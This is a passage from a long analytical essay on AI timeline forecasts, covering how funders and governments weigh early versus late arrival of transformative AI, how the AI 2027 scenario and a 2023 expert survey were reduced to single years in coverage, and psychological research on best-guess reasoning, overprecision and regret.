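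Another funder, EA Funds, argues for open calls in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have thought to request. It also finds it plausible that money should be committed early, because the next 12 to 18 months will do much to determine whether the field grows large enough "in time". That phrase implies a deadline, but if AI arrives in 2045, it will matter much less whether the field reaches the right size in 2028 or 2030.

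Longview Philanthropy's public description of its *Frontier AI Fund* doesn't separate grants by how soon they are expected to pay off either. The fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, for work ranging from research and engineering to communications and advocacy. Advocacy could mean a campaign for a bill this year or a movement that needs a decade to grow.

A breakdown of funding by how long projects take to pay off would help, but a small share for slow projects wouldn't prove neglect. Some grants, like Project A, do good whenever AI arrives, and a funder may have received few good proposals for slow projects. The best evidence would be rejected applications. If funders regularly turned down projects with a 20% chance of paying off in time and more than five times the benefit of those they accepted, they would be undervaluing late arrival. Coefficient Giving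 says it turns down many proposals, including good ones, but it has not published the details needed for this comparison.

### Funders outside AI

The most direct testimony about funders is in a footnote by researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. They had heard potential funders doubt that work outside AI was worth supporting. They also described pressure on projects either to achieve a lot in the next couple of years, before AGI arrives, or to be designed for a world that already has AGI.

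A project that needs ten years in a world without AGI fits neither description. A funder who sees a 30% chance that AGI will take more than ten years should still consider such a project if its benefits are large enough. But the footnote is second-hand and omits how many funders the researchers heard from, how much money those funders control and whether any of them rejected a grant for this reason.

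Some large grants suggest that funders don't neglect late arrival. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, as *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports. Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off and cited expected growth in future funding. A funder who believed that AI would soon make all other work pointless would not do this. But the grants needn't be a bet on late arrival. An insecticide-treated mosquito net lasts about three years, so it can do nearly all its good before AI arrives, even on quite an early forecast.

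Coefficient Giving has also offered $10 million to $30 million for work on global health in an era of transformative AI, according to ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The call covers research, policy and fieldbuilding that would help people in poorer countries benefit from advances in AI and avoid the risks. This work belongs to the second category in the Rethink Priorities footnote, projects designed for a world with AGI.

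Funders who focus on AI may give late arrival too little weight, but some other funders may give it too much. In the second half of 2026, a grantmaker who funds alternatives to animal products wrote that people who fund work outside global catastrophic risks were "not acting as if we've priced it in", "it" being the possibility of early transformative AI. The grantmaker saw at least a 50% chance of arrival within one to six years, and wanted colleagues to support more projects that would still be useful if that happened. One example was lobbying for laws that would let cultivated meat reach shops, since AI might solve the scientific problems quickly and leave regulation as the main obstacle. The grantmaker was only about 70% confident in this criticism, but knows many of the people involved.

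### Governments may neglect both

Ord repeated in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that governments, like those non-AI funders, give too little weight to early arrival. His earlier essay, *Broad Timelines*, attributes this to two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe any date within the credible range. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which may not happen until AI is about to arrive and only crude responses are left.

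This is one researcher's judgement, partly about what ministers would do if experts explained the full range to them. Ord does not measure how much any government spends preparing for different dates.

A government can neglect both early and late arrival. A minister who expects no transformative AI before the next election, and gives it no further thought, has prepared for neither. Late arrival leaves time for slow measures such as treaties and new institutions, but somebody has to start them. Ord wants governments to begin this work now, alongside emergency preparations for AI that comes soon.

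One of Ord's examples even suggests that a government gave too much weight to early arrival. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which slows Chinese AI development in the short run but encourages China to build its own chip industry. Ord writes that the White House considered this risk when drafting the rules but was focused on shorter timelines. By 2035, China would have had 13 years to catch up. If Ord is right about the officials' reasoning, they gained an advantage in the early years but risked a disadvantage later. That could still have been a good decision, depending on how likely they thought early and late arrival were.

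### Does the AI safety community lean towards early arrival?

Ord is less certain about the people who already work on making AI go well, because it is hard to know the full range of their work. He thinks they hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival. But appeals are an imperfect guide to what people are doing, since anyone who thinks time is short has more reason to make one.

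A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted Ord's case for wide forecasts but denied that the community was well prepared for early arrival. The reader thought too many people were working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and too few on slowing AI down. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. The reader also complained that researchers working on other AI problems usually assume there will be years to act on their results. Almost none of the reports the reader had seen discussed how to solve those problems if AI arrived soon.

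The Summit survey gives this view some support. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety, which ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. However, respondents may have thought technical research was valuable but already better funded, and their answers don't show how soon they expected policy work to succeed.

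Ord and the forum reader may also be classifying the same work differently. Suppose a researcher who fears that AI will arrive in 2029 starts an alignment project that turns out to take ten years. Because the fear of early arrival motivates the project, it adds to the impression of urgency that worries Ord. But the project can succeed only if AI arrives late, so it doesn't fill the gap that the forum reader sees. Anyone counting the community's work would have to record how long each project needs as well as when its founders expected AI to arrive.

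## Why are forecasts passed on as a single year?

If a forecaster thinks transformative AI could arrive in a wide range of years but a funder hears only "2027", the funder may neglect late arrival without making any error in reasoning. Two forecasts, the *AI 2027* scenario and a 2023 survey of AI researchers, are documented well enough to show where the range was lost.

### How *AI 2027* got its year

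Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the choice of year in a comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*. When the group began drafting in January 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo led the project, and the group meant the scenario to represent his view rather than a compromise. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the group kept 2027 because the draft was nearly final and changing the year would have taken a lot of work.

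In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland said the authors could adjust the amounts of computing power in the story without disturbing much else, but not the year or the speed of events. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written the story one period at a time, each following from the last, so delaying one milestone would have affected everything after it.

The AI Futures Project has since published a history of both men's medians for AGI:

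| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When drafting began, Lifland's median was 11 years later than the date in the story he was helping to write. At publication it was still four years later, and 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median either. The team could defend 2027 as the mode, since Lifland says almost everyone on it thought that year was at or near the most likely one. He now thinks it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's. He didn't consider doing so at the time because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was in charge.

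A detailed story has to be set at a particular time, so it can't easily show a range of dates. "AI 2027" shows doubt about the outcome by having two endings, one disastrous and one hopeful, partly because its writers worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings branch from the same events in 2027, so the reader sees only one possible date.

Stories also tend to leave out delays. Suppose building transformative AI takes ten steps, and each step independently has a 10% chance of taking a year longer than expected. The story with no delays has a 35% chance of coming true. A story in which only one particular step is delayed has about a 4% chance. A writer looking for the most likely story should therefore choose the one without delays, even though there is a 65% chance that at least one step will be delayed.

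On AXRP, Lifland described the same problem with dramatic events. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years. Lifland and his co-authors tried to correct for this by including some surprising events, but he thinks they probably included too few. Without the same correction for delays, the story will move faster than they expect real events to.

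### What readers learned about the date

*AI 2027* did disclose that its date was uncertain. In the first footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they disagreed about timelines and that the story showed "something like our mode" rather than their medians. Co-author Scott Alexander was more explicit in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, where he suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance of things moving that fast. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note about the mode to the scenario's introduction.

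Many people instead learned of the forecast from the news. A *New York Times* column on the launch, republished by The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), quoted Kokotajlo as predicting that AIs would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". The column also described his sequence of milestones, which began with a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold".

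Kokotajlo later said that he had mentioned his slightly longer timelines in several interviews, including the one for this column, but they did not appear in print. The columnist was willing to print a probability, since the column gave Kokotajlo's 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, but it gave none for the date. Some detail was also lost before any journalist was involved, because Kokotajlo himself used the phrase "by the end of 2027 or so" when his median was 2028.

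When the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times, he told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". The word "may" shows that the date is uncertain, but listeners can't tell from it whether the alternative is 2029 or 2060.

The forecast reached many people in this form. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in the first few weeks, though it is not known how many of them opened the footnote. Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

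Readers concentrated on timing more than the authors had anticipated, and Lifland thinks the title contributed to this. He was pleased that many readers came to believe AI could arrive quickly, since that was roughly the intended message. Others fixated on 2027 as the exact year, or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

### How the press covered the revisions

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 several news outlets reported that the group had changed its mind. *The Guardian*'s story, which the Irish Examiner republished as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The technology site eWeek headlined its version *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo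 and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and superintelligence to follow in 2034.

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so a reader who compared that date with the new model's would see a delay of more than six years. The AI Futures Project objected that such comparisons mix two kinds of number: an old most likely date and the date its new model produces when every input is set to its median value. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved less, from 2027 to 2028 or 2029.

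Several outlets also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo. The model's website used Lifland's settings by default and was labelled as doing so beside the graph, but Kokotajlo was better known. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and wrote to the publications it had criticised, one of which replied and denied that its article contained any errors.

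A single date exaggerates revisions because the new date appears to replace the old one entirely, whereas a distribution shifts more gradually. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo, after revising his forecast, still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who had heard only "2027" and then "2034" would not have known this, and would have gone from ignoring the late years to ignoring the early ones, although Kokotajlo took both seriously throughout.

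The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a piece headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so those at the low end thought it probably would not. The headline fits better with their forecast for an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they all thought likely in 2027.

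Critics also reduce forecasts to a single year. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accurately reported the 35% to 65% range, then summarized it, with a footnote, as a prediction of "superintelligence in 2027". In the next sections he argues about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence, which requires treating the two as separate milestones. But a reader who remembers only the summary will remember one year rather than several probabilities and at least two milestones.

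In the same month, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a report for the defence news site Defense One, said superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording could describe a 5% or a 60% chance of this happening. It also gives only the early end of the range, so an official planning multi-year programmes would learn nothing from it about how long they might have.

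### The case for naming one year

Naming an early year can be a reasonable way to warn people. If AI arrives soon, the useful preparations have to start now, and most people outside the field were not expecting it soon. A reader of Ord's essay argued that a leader in AI forecasting should be willing to warn the public about a serious risk that may come much sooner than people expect, even if the chance of it coming that early is below 50%. Lifland gave this argument some weight when the group settled on 2027, although he isn't sure it was decisive.

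A dated story also has advantages over a graph. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that more people will read it to the end. A dated story also gives critics something specific to dispute, whereas "AI could arrive at any time in the next few decades" is hard to dispute or act on.

A reader called the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". Lifland replied that a scenario can be set in that year if it falls roughly between the author's 15th and 85th percentiles and the author is open about what it represents. The percentile test is easy to pass. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, every year from 2028 to 2036 falls within those limits, so a scenario called *AI 2036* would pass it too. Readers therefore depend mostly on the author's openness, and a footnote does little to inform someone who has only heard the title.

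The same reader wished the group had chosen a year between 2028 and 2030. The reader expected that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, the public would conclude that the forecasters are always wrong and miss the rest of the message. Ord has the same worry, because he thinks most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Since the November update, 2027 has looked more likely to be about right, at least for the automation of AI research. But a forecaster can't rely on that when choosing a title, because even the most likely year, if it has a 20% chance, will be wrong four times out of five.

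Another objection, raised in a LessWrong discussion, is that early dates spread more easily than late ones because they are more surprising. Early arrival may deserve more attention than its probability alone suggests, but one participant pointed out that there is no reason to expect the extra attention it gets online to match the extra attention it deserves. The participant suggested correcting for how easily early forecasts spread before deciding how much extra emphasis to give them.

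Another participant thought the emphasis on early arrival made sense for decision-making, but still expected it to leave many people believing that experts had confidently predicted short timelines. This participant offered to help produce something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines. The AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, but *AI 2040* proposes deliberately delaying superintelligence until that year, Axios reported. Planners still have no equally famous scenario in which AI simply takes longer than expected.

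Whether a single vivid year helps readers depends on what they already believed. The title *AI 2027* reached people with different expectations. A minister who has never considered AI arriving this decade needs the warning, because it introduces that possibility. A student who already expects early arrival doesn't need it, and may take the year as a deadline and drop out of a doctorate.

### One survey, two medians

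The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked thousands of AI researchers about the future of their field. Its 2023 round is too old to guide plans now, but it shows how writers can drop a published range when they cite a survey. Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and checked how other writers had cited them.

Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption by employers. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations, or nearly all. Yet the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

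The survey introduced the two questions slightly differently. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, and the occupations version came after questions about particular jobs. Neither difference seems enough to explain such a large gap.

The survey also asked each question in two directions. Half the respondents received a probability and estimated the number of years, while the other half received a number of years and estimated the probability. For tasks, the typical respondent in the first group gave 20 years for a 50% chance. The typical respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance for 20 years and a 50% chance for 40 years. Reversing the question therefore doubled the estimated time to a 50% chance. A median from such a survey depends heavily on how the question is asked, and quoting the median alone hides this.

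The survey gave the two medians equal prominence, but most of the writers who cited them did not. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of these gave only the tasks result, and one gave both. If the six had each chosen one result at random, the chance of all of them picking tasks would have been 1 in 64.

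Seven articles are a small sample, and the pattern may have an innocent explanation, since "every task" sounds closer to what many people mean by AGI than "every occupation" does. Still, readers of those six articles saw the earlier date and did not learn from them that a nearly identical question had produced a date in the next century.

The tasks result also had its own wide range, which a median of 2047 hides. Adamczewski's figures allow a comparison:

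| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, pooled by Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The occupations median here differs slightly from the published 2116 because Adamczewski recalculated it.

He pooled the two questions because he thinks one headline result will spread furthest whatever authors do. If they publish two, readers can pick whichever suits them. He also urged authors to report two points from the pooled result instead of only its median. Full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. If there is room, he would add how much the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

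Two points are clearly better than one, because readers can see that the forecast covers decades and that a fifth of the probability lies beyond the later date. But Adamczewski also offered a shorter version for audiences who need something simpler, in which experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This version omits the probabilities, so readers could easily take the two dates as firm limits, even though the forecast gives a 40% chance that the real date falls outside them.

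The pooled range is also somewhat suspect. It spans 55 years, while the range for tasks alone spans 79, so adding a second set of very different answers narrowed the forecast. The main reason is that Adamczewski used the median expert's probability for each year, while the original analysis used the average. The median gives less weight to a minority who expect very early or very late arrival. He was open about this, and rated his confidence that it improved on the original method as "very low". Still, anyone who reports his two dates is passing on a range that depends on that choice.

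### Do ranges confuse people or cost trust?

Forecasters may fear that a range will sound evasive. One reader of Ord's essay had told friends that AI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and felt that most of them found this "pathetically vague and unhelpful". Psychologists have tested similar worries on other topics.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. On this evidence, a forecaster loses less trust by giving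 a numerical range than by adding that the figure is very uncertain.

Ranges and probabilities can also improve decisions. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had volunteers play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they chose whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. The better choice depends on whether the probability of freezing passes a threshold, as in the funder's choice between Projects A and B. Across three experiments, people given uncertainty estimates made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people given only a temperature. They also remained more willing to act on the forecasts when these became less accurate.

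The fear of confusion has better support, particularly when the range appears in a picture. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), Joslyn and Savelli describe what they call the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a picture of uncertainty for a definite quantity. For example, when shown a range of possible values for the day's highest temperature, some people read the two ends as definite forecasts of the daytime high and the overnight low.

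Someone who sees an AI forecast drawn as a bar from 2027 to 2050 might take it for a schedule, with AI beginning to transform the world in 2027 and finishing in 2050. To prevent this, the forecaster can state that transformative AI will arrive at one time, and that the bar shows when that might be.

These experiments only partly settle the matter for AI. People can learn how far to trust weather forecasts by checking them day after day, but transformative AI can arrive only once. The ranges in the experiments were also far narrower than Kokotajlo's, which spans more than two decades, and a listener might reasonably conclude from a range that wide that the forecaster knows nothing. Even so, the results give little support to the belief that ranges badly damage credibility, and the January 2026 headlines show that a single year can damage it too.

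### Wordings that keep the range

Ord suggested that the reader with the impatient friends tell them, roughly, that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is short enough for conversation and mentions two dates. It also fits quite different forecasts. Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve gave a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, so "probably before 2040" was a safe description of it. On Ord's own curve, which has a median of 2038, the chance of arrival before 2040 is only a little more than half.

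That flexibility makes the sentence useful for describing experts as a group, but it doesn't give a planner enough information. "Can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%. Listeners also have to infer the chance of arrival after 2040 by turning "probably before" into "possibly after". A reader of the AI Futures Project's January post recommended agreeing on a fixed set of probability words, so that "probably", for instance, would always refer to the same range of percentages. This would help if listeners knew the ranges.

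According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own short answer in November 2025 was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". That answer is honest, but most people would probably picture a few years either side of 2030. It also expresses the uncertainty only in words, the format that reduced trust more in experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

For policymakers, Ord prefers to describe Kokotajlo's distribution in units they already use. He would say that AI could arrive any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that a listener who hears this as "no idea when it will happen" has missed some of the forecast's information. But he thinks "no idea" is still a much better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would understand as three to five.

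Another participant in the discussion proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. American universities already publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of their students' admission test scores, and applicants seem to understand them. The reader who had asked for help thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people they knew, and the two nearly agreed to give only the 25th and 75th percentiles.

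On Kokotajlo's March curve, those two percentiles fall in late 2028 and in 2036. A forecaster could have said that AI had about a one-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and about the same chance of arriving after 2036. That is hardly longer than giving the median, and the funder in the worked example would have learned almost exactly what they needed to know about Project B. Someone considering a 25-year project would have had to ask for one more number, because these two don't show that the last tenth of the probability lay beyond 2050.

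## Why do people who know the full range still reason from its centre?

A funder can know that Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve leaves a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037 and still reject Project B, the slow project, because "AI is coming in 2030". Reporting the range more clearly won't help this funder, who already knows it. Psychologists have documented several habits that could explain the choice, though mostly in experiments unrelated to AI.

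### Treating the likeliest case as certain

Someone with a sore throat probably has a cold but may have flu. To judge whether they will be fit to travel on Friday, they should consider how long each illness lasts and give the cold more weight. Many people instead decide that they have a cold and consider only how long a cold lasts.

Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, examined this habit in problems where people base one uncertain conclusion on another. According to a US Army report, Johnson's *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (1974), people using the best-guess strategy first judge what a piece of evidence would mean if it were certainly true, then "shade" the answer to allow for doubt.

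Johnson gave 22 enlisted men reports from sources of known reliability and asked which of two hypotheses each set of reports favoured, and by what odds. The men usually gave odds that were too cautious, but they didn't lower them enough for unreliable sources, and with the least reliable they were generally overconfident. They seemed to treat reliability as a simple multiplier.

Suppose that tanks near a border would favour an attack by 9 to 1, and that no tanks would favour no attack by 9 to 1. A scout who is right 60% of the time reports tanks. Multiplying 9 by 0.6 gives odds of 5.4 to 1 for an attack, but the correct odds are about 1.4 to 1. The correct figure accounts for the 40% chance that the scout is wrong and there are no tanks, which would be evidence against an attack.

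Shading fails completely for Project B. A funder who assumes arrival in 2030 values the project at zero, and taking a percentage off zero to allow for doubt still leaves zero.

### Experiments with children's drawings

In 1994 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross began publishing experiments on how people make predictions about something when they are unsure which category it belongs to. They found that changing the features of the less likely category generally made no difference to people's predictions. *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012) describes a later version of the task that can show how each person reasoned.

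Participants see sets of coloured shapes that several children have supposedly drawn. Federico has drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. The experimenter then mentions a new square and asks who probably drew it, how likely that is, and what colour it is. Most people correctly choose Federico and put the probability at around 65%. One colour is slightly more common among Federico's drawings, but another is more common when Cyrus's are included, so the predicted colour shows whether a participant considered both children.

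In one experiment, only 30% of answers matched a prediction based on both children. Of 47 participants, 22 consistently based their predictions on one child and 7 consistently used both. Those who considered only one had just said there was about a one-in-three chance that Federico had not drawn the square, but they ignored that chance when they predicted its colour.

Even the 30% may be too high, because a participant can give the right answer by miscounting or guessing. When Murphy and colleagues changed the drawings so that Cyrus's gave no support to the second colour, people still chose it 12% of the time. Murphy and colleagues estimated that participants combine the categories in only about a quarter of their answers in such experiments.

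In another version, two children were equally likely to have drawn the new shape, and participants recognised this. Their answers still reflected both children only 48% of the time, about the same as when one child was more likely. Otherwise they predicted from just one child's drawings. When one set of drawings was above the other on the page, 14 of the 16 participants favoured the top set.

Making people write down a probability for every child did raise the share of answers that used both children, from 34% to 69%. When the experimenters instead told people that a shape was 67% likely to be one child's and 33% likely to be another's, only 32% of answers used both. The researchers think that a category stays in mind when people work out its probability themselves, but not when they merely read it.

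If the same holds for AI, a funder could read Ord's split of Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term and still plan for the most likely term. Asking the funder to fill in the four probabilities might work better. The Summit survey asked leaders only for their 25% and 50% years, so it gave them no reason to think about the years after the median.

### When do people consider more than one case?

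People can combine cases when something brings the less likely one to mind. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* (2010), found that people used several categories when the likeliest one gave an ambiguous answer. But in Ross and Murphy's *Category-based predictions* (1996), participants who read stories in which a person or object could belong to either of two categories used only one, even when the story stressed the uncertainty.

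In one such story, a stranger at a house is probably an estate agent but could be a burglar. People asked about the sturdiness of the doors should have considered the burglar, but in most conditions they ignored that possibility. More people considered the less likely category when Ross and Murphy asked about features more closely associated with it. Planners might likewise remember late arrival when a question is obviously about the long term, such as whether to sign a 20-year treaty, but forget it when choosing this year's grants.

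Choosing an action may also make people more careful than predicting a colour. In *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (2014), a professor has to choose a book for a student who is 65% likely to study science and 35% likely to study business. The figures show how many students in each subject find each book useful:

| | Science students | Business students | Chance that this student finds it useful |
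|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's book | 65% | 3% | 43% |
| Jones's book | 41% | 78% | 54% |

Smith's book is better for the more likely kind of student, but Jones's is the better choice overall. Across several such stories, participants chose the best overall option 56% of the time. A second pair of experiments added a third option and checked that participants had taken in the probabilities, and the figure rose to 70%, much higher than in most of the drawing experiments.

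But many participants also chose the compromise option when it was wrong. If the student is at least 90% likely to study science, the professor should bring Smith's book, yet participants chose the compromise 24% of the time in the first experiment and 34% in the later ones. Some were apparently averaging whatever numbers they saw, without asking how much the less likely case mattered. A funder who did this would support slow projects even if the chance of late arrival were too small to justify them.

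Reasoning from a best guess can lead people to ignore either early or late arrival, depending on their forecast. On Kokotajlo's March curve, arrival before January 2037 is more likely, so someone who considers only the likelier case ignores the later years. They would ignore the early years if they used Ord's curve, on which arrival after that date is slightly more likely. This could help explain why people whose median forecast is late do so little to prepare for early arrival. Ord considers that lack of preparation the bigger mistake in government.

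The result also depends on how the planner divides up the future. Brazil may be the team most likely to win the World Cup even though a European team is more likely to win than a South American one. When psychologists gave people data with this structure, people's first judgement about which group a case belonged to affected their later predictions, although the data had not changed. Similarly, the most likely year in Kokotajlo's March forecast falls outside its most likely presidential term. Two planners who each rely on their best guess could therefore plan for different dates after seeing the same forecast.

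These experiments were small, and the participants had little at stake. In some similar experiments, people seem to have ignored the categories and looked for features that often occurred together. Arrival years, unlike children's drawings, come in order, so a planner who thinks about 2030 may naturally consider 2031 and 2032 too, but is less likely to consider 2045.

### Intervals that are too narrow

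The best-guess reasoner has a wide forecast but doesn't use it, whereas other people's forecasts are too narrow to begin with. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy use the term overprecision for being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They distinguish it from overrating one's own performance and from wrongly believing oneself better than others. Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people to answer factual questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the answers. Moore and Healy report that such ranges often contain the answer less than half the time.

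Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval ends in January 2037, leaving a 10% chance of later arrival. At that probability, Projects A and B are worth the same. But if the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time, and the misses are split equally between the two sides, the chance of later arrival is 25%. B is then worth 25 and A is worth 10.

Overprecision removes years from both ends of a forecast, but it removes more late years than early ones when the forecast extends further after the median than before it. Kokotajlo's March interval started three years before the median and ended at least 20 years after it. Someone who halved both distances would lose a year and a half at the early end and at least ten years at the late end.

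People sound overconfident about AI. Carlini (2024) asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to make forecasts because many people he spoke to were very sure where the field was going. He thought they would have been equally sure five years earlier and would have been wrong. His impression came from conversations, but a few forecasting records allow a more direct check.

One tally covered 16 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about half the answers should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but only two did. Well-calibrated forecasts would have about a 1 in 480 chance of two or fewer if the questions were independent, but a single advance in AI can affect many questions at once. The two answers inside the range were both counts of papers published on a topic, which are easier to extrapolate than most things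 about AI.

Another comparison covered forecasts of how AI would score on two tests by June 2023. The forecaster who made it judged that he and the Metaculus crowd had been well calibrated. A group of AI experts had medians similar to his but had probably been overconfident about extreme results.

The best evidence against overprecision comes from a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited in 2023. By then, events had fallen outside the panel's 90% intervals only once, because an achievement was taking longer than the experts had allowed for. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. *Through a Glass Darkly* also questions whether the experts were as good as this record suggests, because of the answers to a second survey in 2022. In addition, a whole panel's interval includes the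 disagreements between members, so it can be wide enough even when most members' own intervals are too narrow.

These records all concern fairly specific achievements, most only a few years away, so they don't show whether anyone's interval for transformative AI is too narrow. Someone who tends to give narrow intervals on questions that resolve within a year should still probably widen their interval for one that may take decades.

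### Fear of looking foolish

Even a planner with a well-calibrated forecast may avoid a long project because they fear feeling like a "chump" if AI suddenly makes years of their work obsolete. Ord includes this among the mistakes people make with timelines. A choice can be right and still turn out badly. For example, someone who can afford to lose the stake makes a mistake by turning down a fair coin flip that pays three times the stake, even if they would have lost.

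Decision theorists define regret as the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. For the three projects in the worked example, with the March probabilities, the regrets are:

| AI arrives | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| January 2029 to January 2037 | 48% | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 90 | 0 | 88 |
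| **Largest regret** | | **90** | **12** | **88** |
| **Average regret** | | **22.56** | **8.56** | **23.92** |

A funder who wants the lowest average regret should choose B. Minimising average regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value, because average regret is the value a funder could expect with perfect foresight minus the expected value of the project they choose.

Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the project whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is also B, but the rule doesn't use probabilities, so it can lead to a different choice than expected value does. If the chance of arrival after January 2037 fell to 1%, B's expected value would be only 1 unit, while A's would still be 10. B would still be the choice under minimax regret, because the largest regrets would remain 12 for B and 90 for A.

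So neither rule explains why people avoid slow projects. Ord's "chump" counts only the regret that comes from wasted work. B has a 76% chance of being wasted and A has none, so a funder who cares only about this regret will choose A, ignoring the 90 units they would forgo if AI came late.

This lopsided view is understandable, because a missed opportunity can be much larger than a visible loss and still cause less regret. If AI arrives in 2030, a student halfway through a doctorate will know exactly what they have lost. But if it arrives in 2045, a student who gave up a doctorate in 2026 may never find out what they could have done with it, and no one can point to the institute that a funder declined to start.

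Regret matters if the person who would feel it also makes the sacrifice. A student may reasonably prefer a career with less risk of disappointment, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim. A funder spending other people's money to do good has less excuse. It is hard to tell how often fear of regret drives these decisions, because someone who rejects a ten-year project for this reason can just as easily say that timelines are short.

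### Organisations need a date

Individuals can keep several dates in mind, but an organisation has to write dates into its budgets, hiring plans and contracts. Suppose a foundation's strategy team reads the full forecast and adopts 2030 as a planning assumption. The grants team then asks for results by the end of 2029, and a programme officer who may never have seen the forecast tells an applicant that a project finishing in 2032 isn't eligible. The foundation is now acting as if transformative AI will arrive in 2030, even if nobody there believes it will.

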